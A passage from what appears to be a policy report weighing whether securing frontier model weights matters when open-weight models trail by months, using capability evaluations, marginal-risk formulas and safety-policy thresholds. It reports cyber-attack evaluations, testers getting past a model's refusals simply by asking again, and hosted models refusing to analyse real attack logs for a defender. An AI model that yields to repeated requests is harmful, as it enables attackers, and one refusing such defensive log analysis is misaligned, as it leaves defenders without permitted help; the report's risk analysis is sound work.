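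Chip controls are unlikely to be tight enough to prevent such uses. If a licensing system covered a million chips and lost track of one in a thousand, the missing 1,000 could run about 60 copies of the model in this example. That is far below a frontier developer's capacity, but a group that wanted one copy would need only a small fraction of those chips. It might also be able to rent chips legally. Protecting the weights is therefore much more important than controlling chips for stopping such a group.

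## Does the spread of open-weight models undercut the argument?

Even perfect security for a frontier model's weights would not restrict access to models whose developers publish theirs, and some of those models are now very good. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that pushed Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

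The spread of open-weight models raises a serious objection. If open-weight models match each closed model within a few months, the gap is small to begin with, and outsiders catch up without any help from a frontier model. Suppose a developer finishes a model in June that is excellent at building AI, and nobody outside the company uses it. By about October, outsiders can download an equally good model for free. The developer's precautions have delayed outsiders by about four months, and it has to repeat them with its next model.

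The objection looks especially strong for the ability at issue here. PostTrainBench is the test described earlier in which agents post-train small models. Z.AI's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 39.8 for GLM-5.3, compared with 41.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If these figures are right, someone with GLM-5.3 already has nearly all the help with small post-training projects that those closed models could offer.

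### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. In its previous analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months.

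"Not significantly better" is a standard generous to open-weight models. Epoch recalculated the index many times with randomly redrawn sets of test scores, and counted an open-weight model as matching if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. A model that was probably a little worse could therefore count as a match. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

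Kimi K2.6 shows why the standard matters. It came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By the best estimates, it was five to eight months behind. But its margin of error ran from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2 from the same month.

Epoch gives two reasons why even the longer figure may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and the index can include only models with enough public results.

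How far DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to trail closed models depended heavily on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, it matched closed models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included a private one, PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. On three public mathematics tests, the two models were within three points of each other.

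The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag for hacking alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes mid-2026 tests on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 apprentices, 19 practitioners and 8 experts. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at every level as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, although eight tasks are too few to say much about the expert level.

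GLM-5.2 did less well in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, it got only as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been a frontier model for hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

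AISI concludes from both kinds of test that open-weight models are four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about any other ability, so the result from the long simulation may not apply to building an AI system, even though that is also a long project.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports that warning. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking, as AISI had found, but overall it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

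GLM-5.3, the next model from the same company, has not shortened the lag in hacking. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026. It also puts open-weight models about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble furniture.

| Who measured it | Open-weight model | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
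| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, long simulation | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

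The most recent measurement, from 3 December 2026, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

Nearly all of these results therefore fall between about three and eight months. None of them measures AI development specifically, so the lag in the ability that matters most here is still uncertain.

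They also cover models that people can download but may not be able to run at home. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would need 35 H100 chips, or 40 in servers of eight, which would cost about $140 an hour at the rental price used earlier. For models small enough to run on consumer hardware, Epoch found in August 2025 that the lag was up to a year.

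### Why a lag in months is not a gap in ability

The objection treats a short lag as a small gap, but the size of the gap also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose the length of task that the best AI systems can complete doubles every T months, and open-weight models are L months behind. The best closed system can then complete tasks

2^(L/T)

times as long as the best open-weight one can. With a lag of four months and a doubling time of four months, closed systems can handle tasks twice as long. If the doubling time falls to two months and the lag stays the same, they can handle tasks four times as long.

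| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |

The lag in time can shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. If the lag falls from eight months to four while progress becomes twice as fast, closed systems can still complete tasks twice as long as open ones can. So AISI's finding that the lag on hacking has shortened doesn't show that the gap has narrowed, particularly since AISI also saw rapid advances at the frontier up to February 2026.

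One study of hacking tasks gives real values for both quantities. According to a summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the length of task that models complete half the time has doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The open-weight GLM-5 was also 5.7 months behind the best closed models, so they could handle tasks about twice as long. Those tasks take a human expert a little over three hours, which implies roughly an hour and a half for GLM-5.

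CAISI's method gives another way to see the gap. It treats AI models like students sitting an exam, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

so only the difference between the two matters. CAISI then reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month, scored 1260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time, and on one that V4 Pro would solve 10% of the time, about 61%.

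On the hardest tasks, an open-weight model can fail every time where the most capable closed models sometimes succeed. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were released. In one test, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks. The most capable closed models achieved the worst outcome, which lets the attacker run any code they like on the victim's machine, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 did not achieve it for any.

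Kimi K3 is cheaper to use than the best closed models, as open-weight models often are, and this can make up for part of a capability gap. At advertised prices, AISI's long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could run V4 Pro about 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. The extra attempts would help only with steps that V4 Pro occasionally gets right.

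Other measurements also show a short lag in time but a large gap in scores. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, and Anthropic's Fable 5 had already reached 60. Late in the year, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka placed only 93 days behind, scored 47 on a revised version of the index, while the leading closed model scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

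All these lags also measure how long open-weight models took to reach a level they have now reached, not how long they will take to reach today's frontier. When a closed model makes a big jump, the gap in capability grows at once, but the lag grows only as months pass without an open-weight model that matches the new level. AISI therefore cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

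CAISI gave Mythos Preview a score of 57.2 on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome. Z.AI reports 54.4 for GLM-5.3, which was in use by late August. This early evidence suggests that an open-weight developer nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on this one test in about four months. However, the two organisations ran the test somewhat differently, and GLM-5.3 is further behind on Epoch's broader measure of hacking.

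### How much is left to lose

The measured gaps are large enough that a stolen frontier model would help outsiders carry out long attacks on networks much better than open-weight models can. It would probably also help them with long research projects, given how far ahead the leading model was on AutoLab. It may add little for small post-training projects, where open-weight models are close to closed ones.

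But the objection does limit how much time outsiders could gain by copying the best closed model. They would get its abilities earlier by at most the lag between closed and open-weight models, which is perhaps three to eight months. A single theft could bring later abilities forward by more than this only if the stolen model sped up the outsiders' own progress. Anyone who claims that a leak would give outsiders dangerous abilities years early therefore has to explain the extra time.

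The other half of the objection, that outsiders catch up anyway, is true of any fixed level of capability but not of the frontier. Open-weight models keep trailing closed ones, though a trend can easily suggest otherwise. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through the lag on the Artificial Analysis index, and the line reached zero on 3 December. He didn't take the forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka still found a lag of 93 days.

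Open-weight models have also probably had help from frontier models in keeping up, since some of their developers appear to have distilled closed ones. If distillation accounts for much of their progress, the lag is short partly because frontier models helped others catch up, which is the risk at issue.

The next year may show more clearly how much this help has mattered. Tom's Hardware reports that closed developers have strengthened their defences against distillation, and that the lag for Chinese models could grow to about nine months, from between three and six. An increase that large would suggest that frontier models had been saving open-weight developers several months. But the US has also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips, and Z.AI has reportedly delayed releases as a result. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell which change caused it.

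### When a lost month matters more

It is partly right that a short lag leaves defenders no time to spare and makes each month more valuable, which is the opposite of the objector's conclusion. But by the exposure formula given earlier, losing a month of lead adds a month of exposure only for defences that take longer to build than the lead lasts.

Suppose three defences take 2, 5 and 12 months to prepare. If defenders have a lead of 13 months, they can lose one month and still have all three ready in time. If the lead is eight months, losing one leaves people exposed for a month longer while they wait for the slowest defence. If the lead is four months, losing one prolongs the wait for two defences. Each month therefore matters more as the lead shrinks, until the lead is too short for any of the defences. After that, each further month lost does the same amount of harm.

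If a rule against publishing weights takes a year to pass, it would come too late whether the lead is four months or has been cut to three. A short lag therefore strengthens the case for protecting the lead when defenders can finish something useful within weeks or months, as they often can in cybersecurity, and weakens it when the response depends on slow international rules.

### Models just below the frontier

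If GLM-5.3 is nearly as good at post-training as Fable 5, it also has a proliferation-enabling capability, and anyone can use it without supervision. The argument that this ability matters most in frontier models is based on comparing what models would add if outsiders had equal access to all of them. In practice, outsiders have full access to open-weight models and limited access to closed ones.

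In the example index used earlier, the best controlled system is at 165 and the best uncontrolled one is at 160. If a developer publishes a model at 162, uncontrolled systems are certain to gain two points. A leak of the model at 165 would add five points, but with a 10% chance of a leak, the expected gain is only half a point. A leak would have to be 40% likely for its expected gain to match that of publication. The frontier model could narrow the gap more, but an open-weight model that is clearly better than earlier ones may well end up narrowing it more.

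Kimi K3 was a model of this kind. On the long simulated attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports that Kimi K3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at keeping a long attack going, though it had no confirmed successes on the company's hardest set of tasks. Moonshot then published the weights, which raised the level of capability available to everyone, even though Kimi K3 was well short of the frontier.

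Open-weight models therefore need testing too, and their developers have to do it before release. Zhang (2026) argues for this in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reasoning that publication is irreversible, so a developer has to think in advance about what an attacker might do with the weights.

Refusals built into an open-weight model are a weak substitute for an operator's controls. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint tests, and GLM-5.2 never refused any of the ten attack-building tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

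Z.AI's handling of GLM-5.3 suggests that testing can affect a developer's decisions. The company delayed publishing the weights because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay gives defenders extra time, but only until the weights come out. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had already published the fixes in the browser's code but had not yet sent them to users.

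Governments have so far paid more attention to closed models. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed frontier models reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The article also notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. A test should therefore measure what a new open-weight model would add for attackers and for defenders, beyond the models both can already download.

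### Abilities that appear after release

Even careful testing can miss what researchers call latent abilities, which are abilities that nobody yet knows how to bring out. For example, when Meta released Llama 3 405B, no test could have measured the long reasoning that people later trained it to do.

GLM-5.3 is a more recent and more striking example. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.AI says that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.2 came out in June, and GLM-5.3 followed about two months later.

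| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on Chrome) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym (attacks built in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (long command-line tasks) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| PostTrainBench (post-training small models) | 31.7 | 39.8 |

The developer reported these figures itself, but the improvement on attacks is far too large to be explained by test settings. People who judged the June release by its abilities at the time would have badly underestimated what the same base model could become.

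Some of this skill was newly learned rather than already hidden in GLM-5.2. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.AI deliberately added data and practice environments that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. Z.AI did not intend the model's ability to exploit those flaws to grow as much as it did. Most outsiders probably couldn't have made the same improvements in two months, because Z.AI has expert staff and far more chips than they do.

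Models can sometimes do better without more training. In the study of hacking tasks, researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex a larger token budget on the tasks it had failed. The length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. This increase of about 3.4 times is larger than the twofold gap between closed models and GLM-5. If open-weight models respond similarly, some of the apparent gap may reflect how much computing power the testers used. AISI also thinks its results slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

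Latent abilities partly support the objection, because the best uncontrolled system may be more capable than any test has shown. The true gap would then be smaller than the measured one, unless closed models have just as much undiscovered ability. New methods usually improve closed models too, so a discovery that improves every published model doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the frontier. But it does let uncontrolled systems acquire a particular ability sooner, even if no developer publishes anything new.

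Open-weight models also give outsiders more use for a model that is good at AI development. If these models can do much more than people have got them to do so far, a capable assistant could find the missing data, training methods or software, and do so again for each new release. The large stock of open-weight models is therefore a reason to worry about strong assistants, as well as a reason to think outsiders already have good ones. Which reason matters more depends on whether a closed frontier model can find improvements that the best open-weight model would miss. The nearly equal scores on PostTrainBench suggest that it can't yet do so in small projects, but they don't show whether it could in a project that takes months.

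## How much does a small capability lead add?

A sceptic can accept that frontier models are ahead of anything outsiders can download and still doubt that a lead of a few months matters. On this view, someone with a model about as good as the best one four months ago can already do most of the same work, so getting the best model would save them a little time and make little other difference.

### Comparing a model with its substitutes

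Marginal risk is the usual way to make this point precise. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the amount by which they increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. A model's explanation of something about a virus may look alarming, but it adds no risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

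Their method has six steps, adapted from computer security. An analyst first names the threat and the people behind it, then describes how much of this risk would exist without open-weight models and which defences are already in place. The fourth step is to look for evidence that the models increase the risk. The last two are to consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, so those six could not show an increase in risk by themselves.

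In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk of open-weight models varied by threat. They judged that the models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the models too. They found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, because the models made these much easier for non-experts to produce. The judgement about software flaws is outdated now that GLM-5.3 can turn security fixes into working attacks. Estimates of marginal risk need updating as the models and tools they compare change.

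A proliferation-enabling capability might help a group adapt an open-weight model for fraud. The existing risk is what the group could build with the best open-weight assistant, and the marginal risk is how much better its system would be with a frontier model's help. Tse and colleagues say that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is cheap and accessible elsewhere, and they suggest basing precautions for a release on how it compares with the best closed models. This reasoning supports giving frontier models the most attention, but it also implies that a model only slightly better than its substitutes adds only slightly to the risk.

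Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover unforeseen risks, and they set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. These omissions are significant here because this kind of help produces another AI system, and perhaps nobody will know at the time what people will do with it.

### What early access adds

*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a preprint by Commey (2026), states the objection mathematically. Suppose a developer withholds a model, and a group that wants one has to steal, distil or build a substitute, or wait for another company to publish one. Commey assumes that the group's chance of success in the next week is the same however long it has been looking. If the rate of success is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that the group is still looking after t years is e^(−λt).

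If the developer releases the model instead, this makes a difference at time t only if the group would otherwise still be looking. Access therefore adds

q·e^(−λt)

to the group's expected capability at that time, where q is how useful the model is to the group. The table uses two of Commey's rates and adds a group with an average wait of four months, similar to the lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models.

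| Group | λ | Average wait | Added after one month | Added after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders with few resources | 0.70 | 17 months | 0.94q | 0.50q |
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 13 months | 0.92q | 0.39q |
| Group with a four-month wait | 3 | 4 months | 0.78q | 0.05q |
| Group that never finds a substitute | 0 | No end | q | q |

The last two rows show how much the answer depends on who gets access. A year after a release, the model has added almost nothing for a group that would otherwise have waited four months for a substitute, but it still adds its full capability for people who would never have found one. Commey is referring to opportunistic attackers, who would use a model if it were easy to get but would not go looking for one. They probably matter less for proliferation, since most of them also lack the chips and patience to build an AI system.

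The answer also depends on whether we measure the gain at one date or over the whole period. After a year the gain is only 0.05q, but by then the group with λ = 3 has had the model for an average of four extra months. Those months would matter to someone worried about a single attack, though someone worried about the state of the world next year could reasonably ignore them.

Commey is concerned that withholding a model may delay defenders more than attackers. At these rates, after a year, a release adds more to defenders than to sophisticated attackers. Withholding a model doesn't hinder an attacker who already has an adequate substitute, though it may still stop others. It can also hinder defence. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the July break-in because hosted commercial models refused to analyse logs containing real attack commands.

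A developer can instead give selected defenders an early copy. If they put protection in place at a rate μ, and the attacker finds a substitute at rate λ, the chance that defenders finish first is at most

μ / (μ + λ)

Commey sets μ at 2.5, which means defenders take just under five months on average. They would then beat the attacker with λ = 0.95 about 72% of the time, but a faster attacker with λ = 3 only 45% of the time. A short lead can still help defenders, but it doesn't guarantee that they finish first.

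Nobody has measured any of these rates, and Commey presents them as illustrations. The preprint then compares four policies, from hosted access to publishing weights with few safeguards, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each policy was best in some of them. Hosted access was best in about 8% of cases when the assumptions covered a narrow range and 32% when they covered a wide one. A developer therefore can't use the results to choose a policy, but can use them to see which quantities someone would need to measure.

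The constant rate is also unrealistic for open-weight models. Developers publish them every few months, and everybody can download a new one on the same day. If the wait were always exactly four months, early access would add the full q for four months and nothing afterwards. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so some groups would also have to wait for a smaller version.

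### When the substitute is nearly as good

A more serious problem here is that Commey assumes a group either has an adequate substitute or has none. But the sceptic is talking about someone who already has a fairly good substitute. If that model counts as adequate, the best model adds nothing, and if it doesn't, the best model adds the full q. Neither answer is right for someone whose model is only slightly worse than the best. Commey recognises that partial substitutes would require a more complicated analysis.

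A rough repair is to let s be the share of the best model's usefulness that the group's existing model already provides. The best model then adds

(1 − s)·q·e^(−λt)

If s is 0.9 and λ is 3, this comes to about 0.08q after one month and 0.005q after a year, which agrees with the sceptic's conclusion. If the existing model is useless for the task, s is zero and the figures are the same as those in the table.

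The answer therefore depends almost entirely on s, which can vary widely between tasks. It is probably close to one for small post-training projects, because the best open-weight models score almost as well as closed ones. It was zero for the most serious attacks in the joint UK and US test on Chrome, because Kimi K3 never succeeded at one. Nobody knows its value for a research project lasting months.

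Both versions of the formula also assume access to a single model. If an outsider could use each new frontier model as it came out, perhaps through a series of false accounts, the advantage would stay at about (1 − s)q for as long as the access lasted instead of fading. Even with a small lead, a developer that leaks continuously is therefore a much bigger problem than one that suffers a single theft.

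### Crossing a threshold

Two models that are almost equally good at short tasks can be very unequal at long ones. Suppose a project has 50 steps, all of which must go right, and the person running it can't repair a failure. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish the project 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 61% of the time. With 200 steps, the figures are 0.2% and 13%, so the better model is about 60 times as likely to succeed.

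The difference is much smaller for someone who can fix mistakes. Over 50 steps, the weaker model fails 1.5 times on average and the stronger one 0.5 times. An expert would have to fix one more mistake, which might take an afternoon, but a beginner who doesn't know what went wrong may have to give up.

The ability to finish research tasks unaided could be an important threshold, because a slightly better model that crosses it would let people who could not have directed the research get results, rather than just saving experts some time. Current models cannot reliably work unaided. OpenAI's own researchers had to intervene in over half of the successful longer tasks.

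CSIS describes a threshold as a gate, set at the height where some harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the actor's resources and expertise as a ladder. Everyone starts with some of the rungs, and AI can add others. One more rung matters a great deal if it is the last one missing, but makes no difference to someone who can already reach the gate or who still lacks several other rungs. For example, a better research assistant would not be enough for a programmer who has no money for chips.

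At any given moment, a small lead probably crosses no important threshold for most people. But models reach more thresholds as they improve. On the illustrative index from earlier, where both sides gain 15 points a year, a five-point lead means that uncontrolled systems reach each new ability four months after controlled ones. During those four months, only the controlled systems have the ability. If three dangerous abilities were spread over the next 30 points, then for about half of the next two years, controlled systems would have a dangerous ability that uncontrolled ones lacked.

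Developers usually can't tell in advance where these abilities lie, so they can't plan to relax between thresholds and take more care near them. This gives them some reason to protect even a small lead all the time.

### Whether the gains compound

A small lead could also grow. An outsider might use the best model to build a slightly better one, use that to build another, and so on. Whether this produces a large advantage depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

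*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) estimates the strength of this feedback for frontier developers. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability, so the same chips produce a more capable model. That model adds to the research effort, which produces better algorithms. Each link in this loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, adjusted for how much harder or easier past discoveries make the next ones. If the result is above one, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers and chips, while a result below one means the acceleration dies away.

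Cunningham and colleagues have rough figures for two of the links:

- **Research to algorithms:** research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of about 1.
- **Algorithms to capability:** when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points.

For the loop to reach a strength of one, each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is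 "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration. They also think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would mean the feedback is even weaker.

On these figures, the strength of the loop is about 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.56 using unrounded inputs. When the strength is below one, a group that is further ahead improves at a slower rate than a group behind it with the same resources, so a head start from a single theft should shrink. But if outsiders had lasting access to help that raised their research productivity, each round of improvement would be 56% as large as the one before. Their algorithms would eventually improve by about 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times as much as the help would achieve directly, which is a substantial gain but far from an explosion.

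The 9% is also an average, and the rate may be higher for the latest models. Suppose, for illustration, that productivity rose only 1.5-fold over the first ten of those 16 points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last six. The recent rate would then be about 16% a point, just above what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger, citing OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and they warn that small differences in skill between companies could then turn into large differences in capability.

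Much evidence, however, points to diminishing returns. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research, and estimates for software and AI algorithms show the same pattern when they leave out help from AI. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Bottlenecks have a similar effect. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive parts, and AI can improve only one. Making that part ten times cheaper cuts the total cost from 2 units to 1.1, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even making it free would only double the efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts it is good at and progress then slows.

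Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have made pre-training 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Many improvements seem to help only people with a lot of computing power. A group with a few rented chips would therefore get less out of the same research assistant than a frontier developer. This offsets some of the advantage that outsiders get from reusing proven methods.

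A small lead may also not last long enough to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes in its analysis of the same feedback the delay between an improvement and the extra research ability it brings. If one round of building and testing takes three months, an outsider with a four-month lead can complete only one before a substitute arrives. If a round takes five days, roughly as long as the post-training project by Zhou and colleagues, the outsider can complete about 24. But most of the improvement in that project came early and cheaply, so the later rounds would probably add little.

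Compounding is a weak reason to worry about a small lead for now, but it would become a strong one if the feedback passed the point that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

### What stays after the lead is gone

The advantage in Commey's formula falls towards zero, but an outsider who has used a model to train a system, collect a frontier model's answers or steal a company's files still has them after everyone else catches up. Commey separately includes a one-time amount for losses that last because nobody can recall published weights, but the size of that amount is also an assumption.

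Even a short lead can be long enough to finish a project. If an outsider would otherwise find substitutes for the best model at a rate of 3 a year, a project that takes one month with the best model has a 78% chance of being finished before the first substitute would have arrived. For a six-month project, the chance is 22%.

However, building something that lasts doesn't always make a lasting difference. Suppose a group uses the best model to build an uncontrolled system in June, but could have built the same system with an open-weight model in October. From October onwards, the group is no better off than it would have been without the best model.

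A small capability lead can have permanent effects if an opportunity closes before other models catch up. Suppose the best model finds a flaw in widely used software in June, the supplier fixes it in August, and an equivalent open-weight model comes out in October. An attacker with the best model has two months to steal files that the fix won't recover, while one who waits for the open-weight model can't use the flaw at all.

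Harm to people is the clearest case, since nothing that happens later can undo an attack. So this argument gives more reason to worry about what people do with uncontrolled systems during the lead than about the systems themselves, which an open-weight release will often make obsolete within months.

### How small steps add up

If people judge each model only against the last, many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose uncontrolled systems are at 160 on the index, and a rule lets developers publish any model at most two points better than what outsiders already have. Once one developer publishes a model at 162, the next can publish one at 164. After ten releases, uncontrolled systems have reached 180, although no single release added more than two points.

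*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes this ratchet problem as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk rises without anyone detecting it. The earlier formula for copying, max(0, c − U), has the same problem, because U goes up after each release and the formula doesn't measure how capable uncontrolled systems have become.

One remedy is to compare new models with an older baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against comparing a new frontier model with every other available model, because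 some widely available models lack sufficient safeguards and could cause significant harm.

Comparing a model only with a fixed, older baseline can overstate the risk of releasing it, though. An exact duplicate of a model that everybody already has would look as dangerous as the original did, even though withholding it would protect nobody. A sensible assessment therefore uses the current baseline to measure what a particular release would change and the older one to measure how much risk has built up.

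European transport regulation avoids the ratchet by requiring that a new system introduce no more risk than the best existing one, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. If every new system meets this rule, the risk level can't rise, however many are introduced. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a new railway system often replaces an old one, while a newly published model adds to those already available.

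Developers can also excuse a release by pointing to what their competitors are about to release. In Commey's formula, λ includes the chance that a competitor will publish something equivalent. Suppose λ is 3 a year, with 2.8 from competitors and the rest from theft. A developer can truthfully say that publishing its model will add only 0.05q after a year, and each of its competitors can say much the same. But if the competitors all held back, λ would be 0.2, and the same release would add 0.82q. Commey takes these rates as given, so the analysis doesn't capture how each developer's decision affects the others' excuses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies that take their competitors' expected models into account could all behave recklessly, partly because each expects the others to.

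The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes the moral objection more bluntly. It imagines a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses and has such poor security that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. The author thinks that similar risks elsewhere would not excuse the laboratory for continuing its work, and that they should not excuse AI developers either.

In the comments on *marginal risk is bs*, the author suggested that, with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another commenter disagreed, giving the example of three developers that each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%, and if one developer stops, it is still 96%. That developer's marginal contribution is 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, so it can truthfully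 claim that stopping would make little difference. If two of the three stopped, the chance would still be 80%, and only a rule that covered all three could reduce it much further.

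## How do safety policies and laws treat this ability?

Company safety policies face the same difficulty, because each one binds only the company that wrote it. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has to add safeguards. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each have one for AI R&D, but these thresholds mostly concern how much a model speeds up the company's own work, not how much it would help an outsider.

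### Google's thresholds

Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) came closest to the argument this report examines. Google treated AI R&D as a kind of misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and described the danger as "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

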